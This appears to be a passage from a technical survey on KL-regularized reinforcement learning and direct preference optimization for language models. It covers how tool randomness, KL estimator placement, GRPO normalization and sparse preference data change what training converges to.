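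The updates proceed differently if the original reference model stays fixed and the values include future KL penalties. In the original tree with β = 1, the first update again gives A a probability of 0.332, because the reference model incurs no KL penalty. After that update, the model chooses optimally between a1 and a2, so the second update uses A's soft value and gives A a probability of exactly 0.517. With exact values, each update corrects one more position, counting back from the end of the response, so the model reaches the tilted distribution after at most T updates if responses have at most T tokens.

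All these results assume that the algorithm can carry out each update exactly. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that ordinary gradient ascent can go wrong even with exact gradients. In their example, the starting model gives the best response a probability of at least 1/6. Training first makes that response exponentially rare while average reward keeps rising, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this, because β must be small for the final model to approach the maximum reward.

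To fix this, they reset the reference to the latest model after each round, which allows a strong penalty in every round. For a simplified class of models, they prove that the number of samples and gradient steps needed with this method depends on how likely the starting model is to produce optimal responses. They treat a complete response as one action, so there is no product of local normalizers. If every round reached its optimum, n rounds with coefficient β would give the tilted distribution for β/n, and responses with equal rewards would keep the same odds relative to each other as in the starting model after every round.

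## Tool outputs and other events the model does not choose

Todorov's solution and the tilted distribution both require a controller that can choose any distribution over the next state. A model writing plain text can do that, but when a model runs code, searches the web or talks to a user, it chooses only its own tokens, and the tool or user writes the rest.

A transcript here means the whole record of the model's tokens, the tool outputs, and the user messages. We can still define a tilted distribution over transcripts, but there may be no model that produces it.

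### A coin the model cannot load

In Zhang's counterexample, the model has only one available action, so the KL penalty is zero. A fair coin then sets the reward to 0 or 1, so the value is 0.5. With β = 1, reweighting the two transcripts instead gives a normalizing constant of (1 + e)/2, whose log is 0.620, and a success probability of 0.731. The model could reach those numbers only by changing the coin's odds, which it does not control.

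The error matters more when the model has a choice. Suppose it can take a sure reward of 0.6 or flip the coin, and the reference model does each half the time. With β = 1:

| Transcript | Reward | Reference model | Tilted transcripts | Attainable optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.525 |
| Coin, win | 1 | 0.250 | 0.369 | 0.238 |
| Coin, lose | 0 | 0.250 | 0.136 | 0.238 |

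The sure option has the higher average reward, and the attainable optimum makes it more likely, but the tilted distribution makes it slightly less likely because it scores the coin at 0.620 instead of 0.5. In general, the tilted distribution scores a chance event by its exponential average, β log E[exp(r/β)], which exceeds the ordinary average whenever the reward is uncertain. For large β, the excess is roughly the variance of the reward divided by 2β, by an expansion Zhang gives for the normalizing constant. The coin's reward has a variance of 0.25, so the approximation gives a score of 0.625 at β = 1.

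The bonus for gambling grows as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, the coin's exponential average is 0.931, close to its top prize. The tilted distribution gives the sure option a probability of 0.035, while the attainable optimum gives it 0.731.

### The chain rule still holds

Write P(o | h) for the probability that the environment returns the output o after the history h. The probability of a transcript is then the product of the model's token probabilities and these environment probabilities. The environment behaves the same way whichever model is calling it, so its factors cancel from the ratio:

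log [π(transcript) / π_ref(transcript)] = Σ_t log [π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)]

The sum runs over the model's own tokens, and each s_t includes the outputs received so far. Averaging over transcripts from the trained model gives the chain rule again, so the token-level and whole-transcript penalties are still the same objective. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) similarly decomposes the KL divergence for conversations with an external environment into KL divergences at individual states.

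The cancellation is also the reason to mask tool outputs. If the software scores an output as though the model had written it, the penalty will usually include a difference between the two models' probabilities for that text, which has nothing to do with the model's behaviour. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) note in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* that earlier work on preference training treated external messages as the model's own text. Their main practical change is to mask those tokens.

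Since the chain rule holds, the objective still equals β log Z minus β times the model's reverse KL from the tilted distribution, now over transcripts. In plain text that divergence can reach zero, but here it may not, so the attainable optimum is the model that makes it as small as possible. For the forced coin, the smallest possible divergence is 0.120, which lowers the value from 0.620 to 0.5.

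PPO optimizes the objective directly, using rewards from real tool calls, so it averages over chance outcomes. Another method instead imitates samples from the tilted distribution by fine-tuning the model on the reference model's transcripts, weighted by exp(r/β), which minimizes forward KL. The model learns to make each choice as often as it appears in the tilted transcripts, including choices that look good only because the coin came up well. In the example with β = 0.1, it would take the sure option 3.5% of the time and earn an average reward of 0.504, less than the 0.55 the reference model earns without any training.

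*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies the simplest version of this method, which keeps only successful transcripts and trains on them. Russo points out that successful transcripts contain "lucky draws" from the environment, which a model can't reproduce by imitating the actions. He also proves that if success is all that matters, exact imitation never lowers the success rate. The improvement may be very small, though. In his example, one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and a model that starts by choosing evenly between them ends up choosing the better one only 50.5% of the time. At β = 0.001, the regularized optimum would almost always choose the better one.

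Russo's guarantee does not cover graded rewards that a developer has converted to success or failure with a threshold, and he warns that thresholds can pull training away from the real objective. If the developer in our example kept only transcripts with a reward of 1, all of them would contain a coin flip. The trained model would then always gamble and earn an average reward of 0.5.

### The Bellman equation with the environment held fixed

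To find the attainable optimum, we need separate rules for the points where the model acts and the points where the environment acts:

V(y) = r(x, y) for a finished transcript y

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp(V(sa)/β) if the model writes next

V(h) = Σ_o P(o | h) V(ho) if the environment acts next

The first two lines are the recursion for plain text. The third is an ordinary average, because the model can't shift probability towards the better tool outputs. The rule for the next token is the same as for plain text. Xiong and colleagues derive the equivalent equations for whole turns, where one action is everything the model writes before the next tool output. Tilting the transcripts would replace the third line with β log Σ_o P(o | h) exp(V(ho)/β).

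In terms of desirability, z = exp(V/β), the third line is a geometric mean. At β = 1, the coin's two outcomes have desirabilities of 1 and 2.718. Their geometric mean is 1.649, while the tilt uses their arithmetic mean, 1.859. The equation for z is no longer linear, so shortcuts that depended on linearity fail. For example, we can't estimate a prefix's desirability by averaging exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations, because that averages over the model's choices and the environment's chance events in the same way. For this case, Zhang suggests training a network to predict the soft value after each action, using the soft value of the next observed state as its target. The data then supplies the ordinary average over outputs.

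Success rates have the same problem. For rewards of 0 or 1, the formula z = 1 − p + p exp(1/β) uses only the reference model's chance of success, p. But a 50% chance can mean that the model solves the problem half the time or that the outcome depends on a coin flip, and training can improve the success rate only in the first case. Suppose the chance of success is 0.9 after one token and 0.5 after another, with β = 0.1. The tilted distribution multiplies the odds of the better token by 1.8, while the local rule multiplies them by 55. The factor of 1.8 is right if success depends on what the model writes later, but the local rule is exactly right if success depends on a random tool.

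The recursion also shows how the transcript distribution changes. Define the luck of an output as V(ho) − V(h), which is how much better things look after the output than they did on average before it. When we add up the token log-ratios, the intermediate values cancel except for the jumps at each output:

β log [π*(transcript) / π_ref(transcript)] = r − V(x) − total luck

Only the part of the reward that didn't come from luck makes a transcript more likely. In the coin example, luck contributes 0.5 to the reward for winning and −0.5 to the reward for losing, so both transcripts have the same log-ratio.

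Two transcripts with equal rewards can therefore fail the equal-reward test. If we raise the sure reward from 0.6 to 1, it matches the reward for winning the coin flip. The odds of the sure option to a winning flip are 2:1 under the reference model but 3.3:1 under the attainable optimum with β = 1, because the optimum weights the flip by its expected reward, even when it wins. So in general there is no response-level prior over transcripts. A weaker version of the rule holds within a turn. From a given history, two messages to the environment keep their reference odds if they lead to the same expected soft value.

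### The same problem in control theory

In control theory, Todorov remarked in 2009 that the restriction rules out "disturbances outside the actuation space". Bušić and Meyn (2018) quote this remark in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost* and add wind and rain to one of his examples, in which a car has to reach a parking spot on top of a hill. Under Todorov's formula, the driver's control would have to change the weather.

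To prevent this, they split the state into a part the controller steers and a part that belongs to nature, and fix the probabilities of the second part. Nature's factor then cancels from the KL cost, and the best control multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the expected value over nature, which is the rule above. For problems that run indefinitely, Todorov's reduction to finding an eigenvector of a matrix no longer works. Bušić and Meyn instead start from a reward weight of zero, where the reference behaviour is optimal, and follow a differential equation as the weight increases. This gives the solution for every weight along the way, and so for every β down to the smallest one of interest. They tested the method on a drone flying through changing wind, with 1,125 combinations of location and wind state, and solved the problem for all the weights in under an hour on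 a laptop. Far from its target, the drone steered less, probably because waiting for a helpful wind worked better.

The same optimism also appears in work that treats control as probabilistic inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes applying the Bayesian reading step by step, conditioning on every step having been optimal. In a deterministic environment, the resulting posterior over actions solves the regularized problem, but in a random one, conditioning also changes the probabilities of the environment's next states. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) describes this as inference over the agent's future observations as well as its actions.

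Levine shows that this amounts to letting the agent control the environment, subject to a KL penalty. The resulting agent may take very risky actions as long as they have some chance of a high reward. His correction keeps the environment's probabilities fixed and chooses only the policy to match the posterior as closely as possible, which gives the Bellman equation with an ordinary average over next states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also describes the optimism as an artifact of exact inference. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, isolates this optimism in a one-step problem with random rewards, where entropy-regularized learning exponentiates each action's average reward, whereas control as inference averages the exponentiated rewards.

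Some methods let a designer choose whether an agent seeks or avoids risk. In *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) replace the KL cost with a Rényi divergence, a family with a parameter α that includes KL as a limiting case. Negative α makes the controller seek risk, and positive α makes it avoid risk. In one simulation, a point mass moved on a landscape with a tall, steep hill and a slightly lower, broader one, and staying near a peak kept costs down. With α = −0.1, the controller preferred the tall hill. With α = 0.1, it preferred the broad one, where a small disturbance was less likely to push it off. With α = 0, it divided its time about equally between them.

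Their formula gives the coin a value of 0.620 for α = 0, 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.380 for α = 2. Setting α to 1 does not solve the problem, because the controller in this framework still sets the whole distribution over next states, and the same α applies everywhere. At α = 1, the value of every state is its average reward under the reference behaviour, so the method becomes the local rule and undervalues what the model can do later. A model with tools needs the exponential average for its own tokens and the ordinary average for the environment's outputs.

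*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses exponential averages to favour the best responses over merely good ones. The averages are over responses sampled from the model, and training can change the probabilities of those responses, so the method doesn't require any control over the environment.

### Which training setups meet the premise

In plain text generation, the model chooses every token, so the tilted distribution holds even when the grader is random. The grade arrives after the last token, and the objective depends only on each response's average grade, which serves as the reward. Exponentiating individual noisy grades and then averaging them would give the wrong distribution.

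Tools meet the premise if their output is a fixed function of the history. Xiong and colleagues rely on this for mathematics problems with a code interpreter, since running the same code usually gives the same result. *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) assumes it in its notation, which writes each output as a function of the call. The premise holds even if the model can't predict the output, as when it searches a saved copy of the web that returns the same pages every time. But if a simulated environment reuses one random seed for each prompt, the model can learn the random outcomes in advance, which won't help it when new ones are drawn after training.

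Live search, code that depends on timing or random numbers, and conversations with people generally don't meet the premise. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) trains models for long information searches. It uses a reference model for KL regularization, includes tool responses in the transcript, and has a language model judge the final answer. If the tools return different results on different runs, such training does not converge to the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/β), however long it runs.

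Direct alignment is also harder in these settings because the DPO loss has no term for luck. Take two transcripts in which the model flipped the coin, one a win and one a loss. The model wrote the same tokens in both, so their log-ratios are equal and the loss always predicts a 50% preference. With β = 1, labelers prefer the win 73% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, and training cannot close that gap. When the transcripts contain different choices, the fitted log-ratios can reflect luck as well as the quality of the choices. Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.9, the total luck is at most four times the square root of its summed conditional variances, so the bias is small when the environment is nearly deterministic.

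Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating the luck with a value network and including it in the loss as a margin for each pair, but they leave this to later work. Their experiments used the code interpreter, where the luck is zero. Preference training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.5% to 83.9% on grade-school problems and from 46.1% to 51.2% on competition problems. These gains support the method for deterministic tools, but Xiong and colleagues did not test it on conversations with a person or another model, where they say the same loss is biased.

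## KL estimators and the objective that training follows

The tilted distribution is the optimum of the standard objective, but training software never computes that objective exactly. It samples responses, estimates the KL penalty from their tokens, and updates the model's parameters along an estimated gradient. If that gradient corresponds to a different objective, the model converges to a different distribution, even if the developer specified the right penalty.

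### Three estimators and two places to put them

Take one sampled token with log-ratio δ, and let u be the reference model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's, so that u = exp(−δ). A blog post by the researcher John Schulman popularized three estimates of the KL divergence at that position:

k1 = δ

k2 = δ²/2

k3 = u − 1 + δ

The average of k1 under the trained model is the KL divergence by definition. Adding u − 1 to k1 gives k3, which has the same average because the ratio u averages to 1, but is nonnegative and usually less noisy. The average of k2 approximates the KL divergence only when the two models are similar.

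In the toy case from the start, the trained model follows "Yes" with "indeed" with probability 3/4 and stops with probability 1/4, while the reference model does each half the time. The estimators then have these values:

| | "indeed" | End token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.405 | −0.693 | 0.131 |
| k2 | 0.082 | 0.240 | 0.122 |
| k3 | 0.072 | 0.307 | 0.131 |

A developer can subtract β times the KL estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. When the estimate is in the reward, the software treats it as a fixed number, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm makes heavily penalized choices less likely. InstructGPT used k1 this way. When the estimate is in the loss, the software differentiates it directly. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, made this second approach popular with k3. GRPO replaces PPO's value function with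 a comparison of several responses to the same prompt.

The parameters affect both the estimate for a given token and how often the model samples that token. The gradient of the average estimate therefore has two parts:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π]

Putting the estimate in the loss gives only the first part, and putting it in the reward gives only the second.

### The gradient of the response-level KL

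Let L be the log-ratio of a whole response, the sum of its token log-ratios δ_1, …, δ_T. The reference model is fixed, so ∇L equals ∇log π(y | x), which averages to zero because probabilities always add up to 1. Only the second part remains:

∇KL = E[ L ∇log π(y | x) ]

Both factors are sums over tokens, so their product pairs every log-ratio with every token's gradient. Earlier log-ratios are already settled when the model chooses y_t, and ∇log π(y_t | s_t) averages to zero at any prefix, so the pairs with earlier log-ratios drop out. This leaves

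∇KL = E[ Σ_t (δ_t + δ_{t+1} + … + δ_T) ∇log π(y_t | s_t) ]

Each token's gradient is multiplied by its own log-ratio plus those of all later tokens, because an early token changes which prefixes follow. In the toy case, raising the logit of "Yes" at the first choice increases that choice's KL divergence at a rate of 0.206. It also makes the model reach the second choice more often, which adds 0.025 to the rate. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the first token affects 999 later penalties, so the later terms together can be much larger than the token's own.

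With the reward included, the objective's gradient multiplies ∇log π(y | x) by r − βL. Zhang rewrites this weight using the tilted distribution π*, as β log [π*(y | x) / π(y | x)] plus a constant that does not affect the expected gradient. The log term is positive for responses that are still less likely under π than under π*.

### What each placement keeps

At the second choice in the toy case, the correct gradient with respect to the logit of "indeed" is also 0.206. The six possible combinations give these average gradients:

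| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.206 | 0 |
| k2 | −0.030 | 0.206 |
| k3 | −0.044 | 0.250 |

Putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient because the term this omits averages to zero. Differentiating k1 as a loss gives only that term, which adds noise but no penalty. Differentiating k2 gives δ ∇log π, which is the correct gradient for a single choice even though the value of k2 is not a correct estimate of the KL. *verl*, a widely used training library, can report the value of k3 while using the gradient of k2.

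Differentiating k3 gives (1 − u) ∇log π, whose average is the gradient of the forward KL at that prefix, as *EMA Policy Gradient* also shows. Tang and Munos (2025) argue in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that this penalty is accidental. The estimate k1 + λ(u − 1) has the correct average for any λ, but its average gradient in the loss is λ times that of the forward KL, so setting λ to zero removes the penalty.

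When k3 is in the reward, the resulting gradient is the correct one minus the forward-KL gradient. Close to the reference model these two gradients nearly cancel, so there is almost no penalty. Further away, their difference can have the wrong sign, as in the table, where the penalty pushes the probability of "indeed" above 3/4. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss adds the forward-KL gradient back and gives the correct total, −0.044 + 0.250 = 0.206.

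A loss that sums separate token estimates over a response also omits the log-ratios of later tokens, even with k2. Squaring the response's total log-ratio L avoids this, because the gradient of L²/2 is L ∇log π(y | x), the full gradient. Tang and Munos note that with k3, the summed token gradients don't match any existing response-level divergence, because the prefixes come from the trained model rather than the reference model.

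### Where the gradients lead

We can work out where each update stops in the A/B tree if we assume exact averages and a separately adjustable distribution at each prefix. Let Q(s, a) be the average reward when the trained model continues after token a. With k2 in the loss for each token, training stops at

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) exp( Q(s, a)/β )

With k3 in the loss, it stops at GX-Chen and colleagues' forward-KL target, with Q in place of the reward and a separate constant Λ(s) at each prefix:

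π(a | s) = β π_ref(a | s) / (Λ(s) − Q(s, a))

With β = 1, the results are:

| Penalty | Probability of A | Odds of a2 to b if both earn 3 |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.517 | 1:10 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.745 | 1:3.7 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.727 | 1:3.1 |

Both loss penalties make A too likely because the update for A leaves out the KL penalty for steering towards a2 afterwards. Both also fail the equal-reward test, which a forward-KL penalty on whole responses would pass because its reweighting factor depends only on the reward. So k3 in the loss responds to reward differences by a different formula than the standard objective does, and it also changes the odds between equally good responses.

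Tang and Munos tested the single-choice case on a problem small enough to compute the tilted distribution. They started training from the reference model and measured the trained distribution's KL divergence from the tilted one. The correct gradient reduced this divergence, and using more samples per update reduced it further. With k1 or k3 in the loss, training got no closer to the tilted distribution. The k3 runs instead approached the forward-KL target.

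### Four configurations in language models

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with a reward for correct final answers and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They sampled five responses of up to 1,024 tokens per prompt and updated each model only on its own fresh samples.

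| Configuration | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus token-level forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Token-level forward KL | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen's stable runs performed about as well as training with no penalty, as expected if the penalty's gradient averages to zero.

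Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable configurations on two in-domain mathematics tests and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward had these average relative advantages over k3 in the loss:

| Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These are relative improvements, not percentage points. To separate the choice of estimator from the choice of gradient, they also trained Qwen with each estimator in both places, using β = 0.1. Both configurations beat k3 in the loss alone. On the science questions, k3 in both places did best, so the estimator itself did not cause the weaker results of k3 in the loss alone.

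This is good evidence that the gradient matters for accuracy, but it's less clear why. Lower values of β gave higher accuracy in both stable configurations, and training with no penalty did best in a separate code-reasoning experiment. The strength of the penalty at a given β also differs between the two configurations. Part of the accuracy gap could therefore come from k1 in the reward restraining the model less, rather than from a better target.

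Shah and colleagues also measured two properties of the response distribution during the Qwen runs. The forward KL from the reference model stayed lower with k3 in the loss, while entropy stayed lower with k1 in the reward. They conclude that neither directly explains the difference in accuracy. Neither measurement tests for the tilted distribution. With 0-or-1 rewards, the tilted distribution gives all correct responses to a prompt the same log-ratio, so researchers could test for it more directly by collecting correct responses to a prompt and checking how much their log-ratios differ. This requires only the probabilities from the two models.

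Whether KL is estimated per token or per response also affects stability. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) studied models that fill in masked tokens across a whole response instead of writing from left to right. They used an approximate log-probability for each complete response and put the KL estimate in the loss. On Sudoku puzzles, k2 trained stably, k1 made some progress and then collapsed, and k3 barely learned. Applied to a whole response, k3 exponentiates a sum over all its tokens, so a response with a log-ratio of −10 has a k3 value of about 22,000. Shah and colleagues computed k3 separately for each token, where such extreme values are less likely.

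### Group normalization changes the objective

GRPO samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the advantage of every token in that response. GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response, which is a separate change to the objective.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, work out what the division by the standard deviation does. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the model is correct with probability p. The standard deviation is then √(p(1 − p)), and for a large group the average update is

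∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇( 2 arcsin √p )

GRPO therefore maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of p. The slope of this function is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. A penalty added after normalization therefore has relatively less influence on very hard and very easy prompts.

This change doesn't by itself affect the odds between correct responses. For any success rate, response-level KL is smallest when the model keeps the reference model's odds among correct responses and among incorrect ones. If the penalty has the right gradient, the arcsine affects only how often the model is correct.

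Putting the penalty in the reward before normalization has a different effect. The software then normalizes r − βL, and the average update becomes

∇(p − β KL) / σ̃

where σ̃ is the standard deviation of r − βL. Yao and colleagues object that this scales the penalty along with the reward, while their intended objective, 2 arcsin √p − β KL, leaves the penalty unscaled. The scale also varies between prompts and depends on β.

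For a single prompt, dividing the whole gradient by a positive number leaves its zero at the tilted distribution. But r − βL is the same for every response at that distribution, so σ̃ approaches zero as the policy nears it, and the division magnifies small errors. Similarly, when all responses in a group earn the same reward, they differ only in βL. Normalization scales those differences to a standard deviation of 1, so β cancels. With groups of five, a model that is correct 10% of the time gets every response wrong in 59% of groups. In those groups the penalty is as strong as the reward normally is, however small β is.

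### The future-KL correction

Yao and colleagues' method, FRPO, normalizes only the correctness reward and then subtracts the penalty separately for each token:

advantage of y_t = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation) − β (δ_t + δ_{t+1} + … + δ_T)

The last term comes from the gradient of the response-level KL. Implementing it takes about ten lines of code because the software already has the log-ratios.

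They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems, with five responses per prompt, a limit of 8,192 tokens and β = 0.01 for FRPO. The table shows results for the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, as the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts was correct:

| Benchmark | GRPO, no penalty | GRPO, penalty in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 96.1 |
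| AIME 2024 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 63.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 45.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 91.4 | 89.1 | 94.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 66.3 | 62.9 | 77.7 |
| MinervaMath | 57.5 | 55.5 | 58.7 |

Putting the penalty in the reward before normalization led to collapse in all three models. FRPO's lead depended on the model. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the ordinary loss penalty beat FRPO on both AIME tests, by 5 and 9 points, and had higher average accuracy on all six benchmarks. Results for the smallest model were mixed. Using the correct penalty gradient therefore doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

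In the largest model, FRPO also ended with higher entropy and less drift than the loss penalty did. These summary measures are consistent with a more varied model that stays closer to its starting point, but they don't measure whether equally correct responses kept the odds relative to each other that they had under the reference model.

FRPO can use k3 for later tokens without biasing the gradient, because k3 has the correct average at every prefix, but the current token must still use its plain log-ratio. The k3 variant that Yao and colleagues tested also replaces the current token's log-ratio, which reintroduces the error caused by using k3 in the reward. With the smallest model and β = 0.01, this variant didn't collapse, and it scored 84.8% on MATH500, compared with 85.3% for the k1 version.

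### Why the two papers disagree about the reward

Shah and colleagues recommend putting the penalty in the reward, but Yao and colleagues report that doing so causes collapse. The most likely explanation is that they compute advantages differently. Shah and colleagues' main experiments use REINFORCE leave-one-out, the method from *Back to Basics*, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the prompt and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, the reward and penalty keep their relative weights, and groups with equal rewards don't inflate the penalty.

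In another experiment, Shah and colleagues trained on responses from older versions of the model, using Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that also omits the division. They set β to 0.005, half Yao and colleagues' value, and training with k1 in the reward was again stable. A small β is therefore unlikely to explain the collapse by itself.

The two recommended methods also have the same average penalty gradient. In leave-one-out training, every token's update includes the log-ratio of the whole response, while FRPO includes only the log-ratios of the current and later tokens. The earlier log-ratios add nothing to the gradient on average, so removing them reduces noise without changing the objective. The experiments also differ in models and response lengths, so testing both penalties with both kinds of advantage on one model would be more conclusive.

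### Changing only the answer

GRPO's token penalty may also affect where in a response the model changes. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) studies training without known answers, where a response earns a reward if its final answer matches the majority answer in its group. It presents a lemma that a k3 penalty on each token favours changing the final answer over the reasoning before it. The proof relies on each changed token adding a nonnegative penalty, the reasoning having many more tokens than the answer, and the reward depending only on the answer.

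The number of changed tokens doesn't measure the size of each change. Suppose the reference model uses two lines of reasoning equally often. The first leads to answer X 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. X earns a reward of 1, other answers earn 0, and β is 0.1. If the trained model still uses both lines of reasoning equally often but always writes X, the KL divergence is 1.20 nats. The tilted distribution also writes X almost every time, but it uses the first line of reasoning 90% of the time, which lowers the KL divergence to 0.69 nats. Changing only the answer therefore produces a larger KL divergence here, even though it changes fewer tokens.

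The lemma fits GRPO's actual updates better. Once the model has learned to write X after either line of reasoning, both lines receive nearly the same reward. A penalty in the loss doesn't penalize choosing the second line for the larger change to the answer that follows it, so little pushes the model towards the first line. Under the same assumptions as for the tree, the model uses the first line 50% of the time with k2 in the loss and 68% with k3, compared with 90% at the true optimum. Without the future penalties, much of the change therefore occurs in the answer instead of the reasoning.

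In Ye and colleagues' majority-vote experiments, accuracy rose and then fell sharply, while the number of different final answers per batch shrank until the model gave the same answer to different problems. Majority voting rewards agreement whether or not the answer is correct, so this collapse doesn't show the effect of the penalty alone. Their remedy prevents both the reward and the penalty from directly updating the answer tokens, and replaces the majority vote with a reward based on each answer's frequency. With Qwen2.5-7B, this method averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for the best majority-vote checkpoint and 43.9% for training with the true answers.

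## What preference data make direct alignment converge to

DPO's loss contains no KL estimate, so it avoids the gradient errors just described. But the loss involves only the responses in the preference data, whereas the tilted distribution assigns a probability to every response. DPO therefore reaches the tilted distribution only if the comparisons also determine the probabilities of all other responses.

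### The ideal case

Take two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, and let η be the probability that a labeler prefers y. Call the difference between their implicit rewards the margin, m. The average DPO loss on this pair is

−η log σ(m) − (1 − η) log σ(−m)

The expected loss is smallest when the margin m equals log [η/(1 − η)], the log-odds that y is preferred to y′. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li et al., 2026) proves this for any function that assigns margins to pairs. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal r(x, y) − r(x, y′), so the best margin is the true difference in reward.

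If chains of compared pairs link all the responses to a prompt, the implicit rewards must match the true rewards up to a constant. Because the model's probabilities add up to 1, that constant is −β log Z(x), and the model is the tilted distribution. This result depends on the reference model, which is the distribution the reward tilts, but not on how often each pair appears or which model generated the responses. Rafailov and colleagues use the model that generated the responses as the reference when they have it, and otherwise train a reference model on the preferred responses.

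The argument assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that each pair has unlimited labels, that the compared pairs connect all the responses, and that the trained model is flexible enough to fit every margin. Real training does not fully satisfy any of these assumptions.

### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has three responses, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and β is 1. Labelers prefer the first response to the second 73.1% of the time, which means a reward gap of 1. Nobody compares the third with anything. The loss is smallest when the first response is e = 2.718 times as likely as the second, and it doesn't depend on the third response's probability. All the models below have the same loss, 0.582:

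| How the third response gets its probability | First | Second | Third | Third's implicit reward minus the second's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution, if the last two have equal rewards | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.119 | 0 |
| Gradient descent from the reference, with a separate logit for each response | 0.598 | 0.220 | 0.181 | 0.50 |
| Staying at its reference probability | 0.585 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
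| Smallest KL divergence from the reference | 0.571 | 0.210 | 0.218 | 0.73 |
| An arbitrary choice | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.900 | 4.20 |

Each row is the tilted distribution for some value of the third response's reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent the tilted distribution for any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, so it can represent the correct row. But the preference data don't determine which row is correct.

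According to Zhang, fitting log-ratios to known rewards similarly identifies the tilted distribution if the training data cover every possible response and the model can represent the target. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that also distinguishes DPO from reinforcement learning by the data coverage each needs. DPO needs data that cover every response any candidate model might write, while methods that sample from the current model need data that cover only the responses the optimal model writes. If a reinforcement-learning run started to favour the third response, the reward model would score it, and a low score would push its probability back down.

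Raheja and Pochhi also describe a hybrid method, HyPO, which adds an explicit KL penalty on responses sampled from the trained model. With a very small weight, this penalty would select the fourth row of the table. Choosing that row means assuming, without support from the data, that the third response is exactly as good as the trained model's average over the other two, 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × 0.

Preference datasets often have only one pair per prompt, so they cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Training on these pairs also changes the probabilities of responses that appear in no pair. In practice, this generalization, rather than the loss, determines most of the distribution.

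### Preferences without a common reward

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if no reward function fits the labelers' preferences. Suppose labelers prefer A to B 73.1% of the time and B to C 73.1% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each preference implies a reward gap of 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and labelers should prefer A to C 88.1% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 73.1% of the time, their preferences still rank the three responses consistently, but no reward function fits all three percentages.

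Wills and colleagues measure such failures by adding the log-odds around a triangle of responses, which here gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. They call the average square of this sum the triangle-curl, and prove that it is zero exactly when preferences follow Bradley–Terry. They also prove a lower bound on the gap between DPO's loss and the best possible loss for unrestricted margins. The bound has one term for the limits of the network and another for the triangle-curl, and a larger network reduces only the first.

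In the example, if all three pairs are equally common, DPO converges to gaps of 0.68 between neighbours and 1.37 between A and C. As comparisons of A and C become rarer, the gaps move towards 1 between neighbours and 2 between A and C. The frequency of each pair therefore affects the result, although it didn't in the ideal case. If the preferences instead form a cycle, where labelers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A 73.1% of the time each, DPO's optimum leaves the odds among the three responses unchanged.

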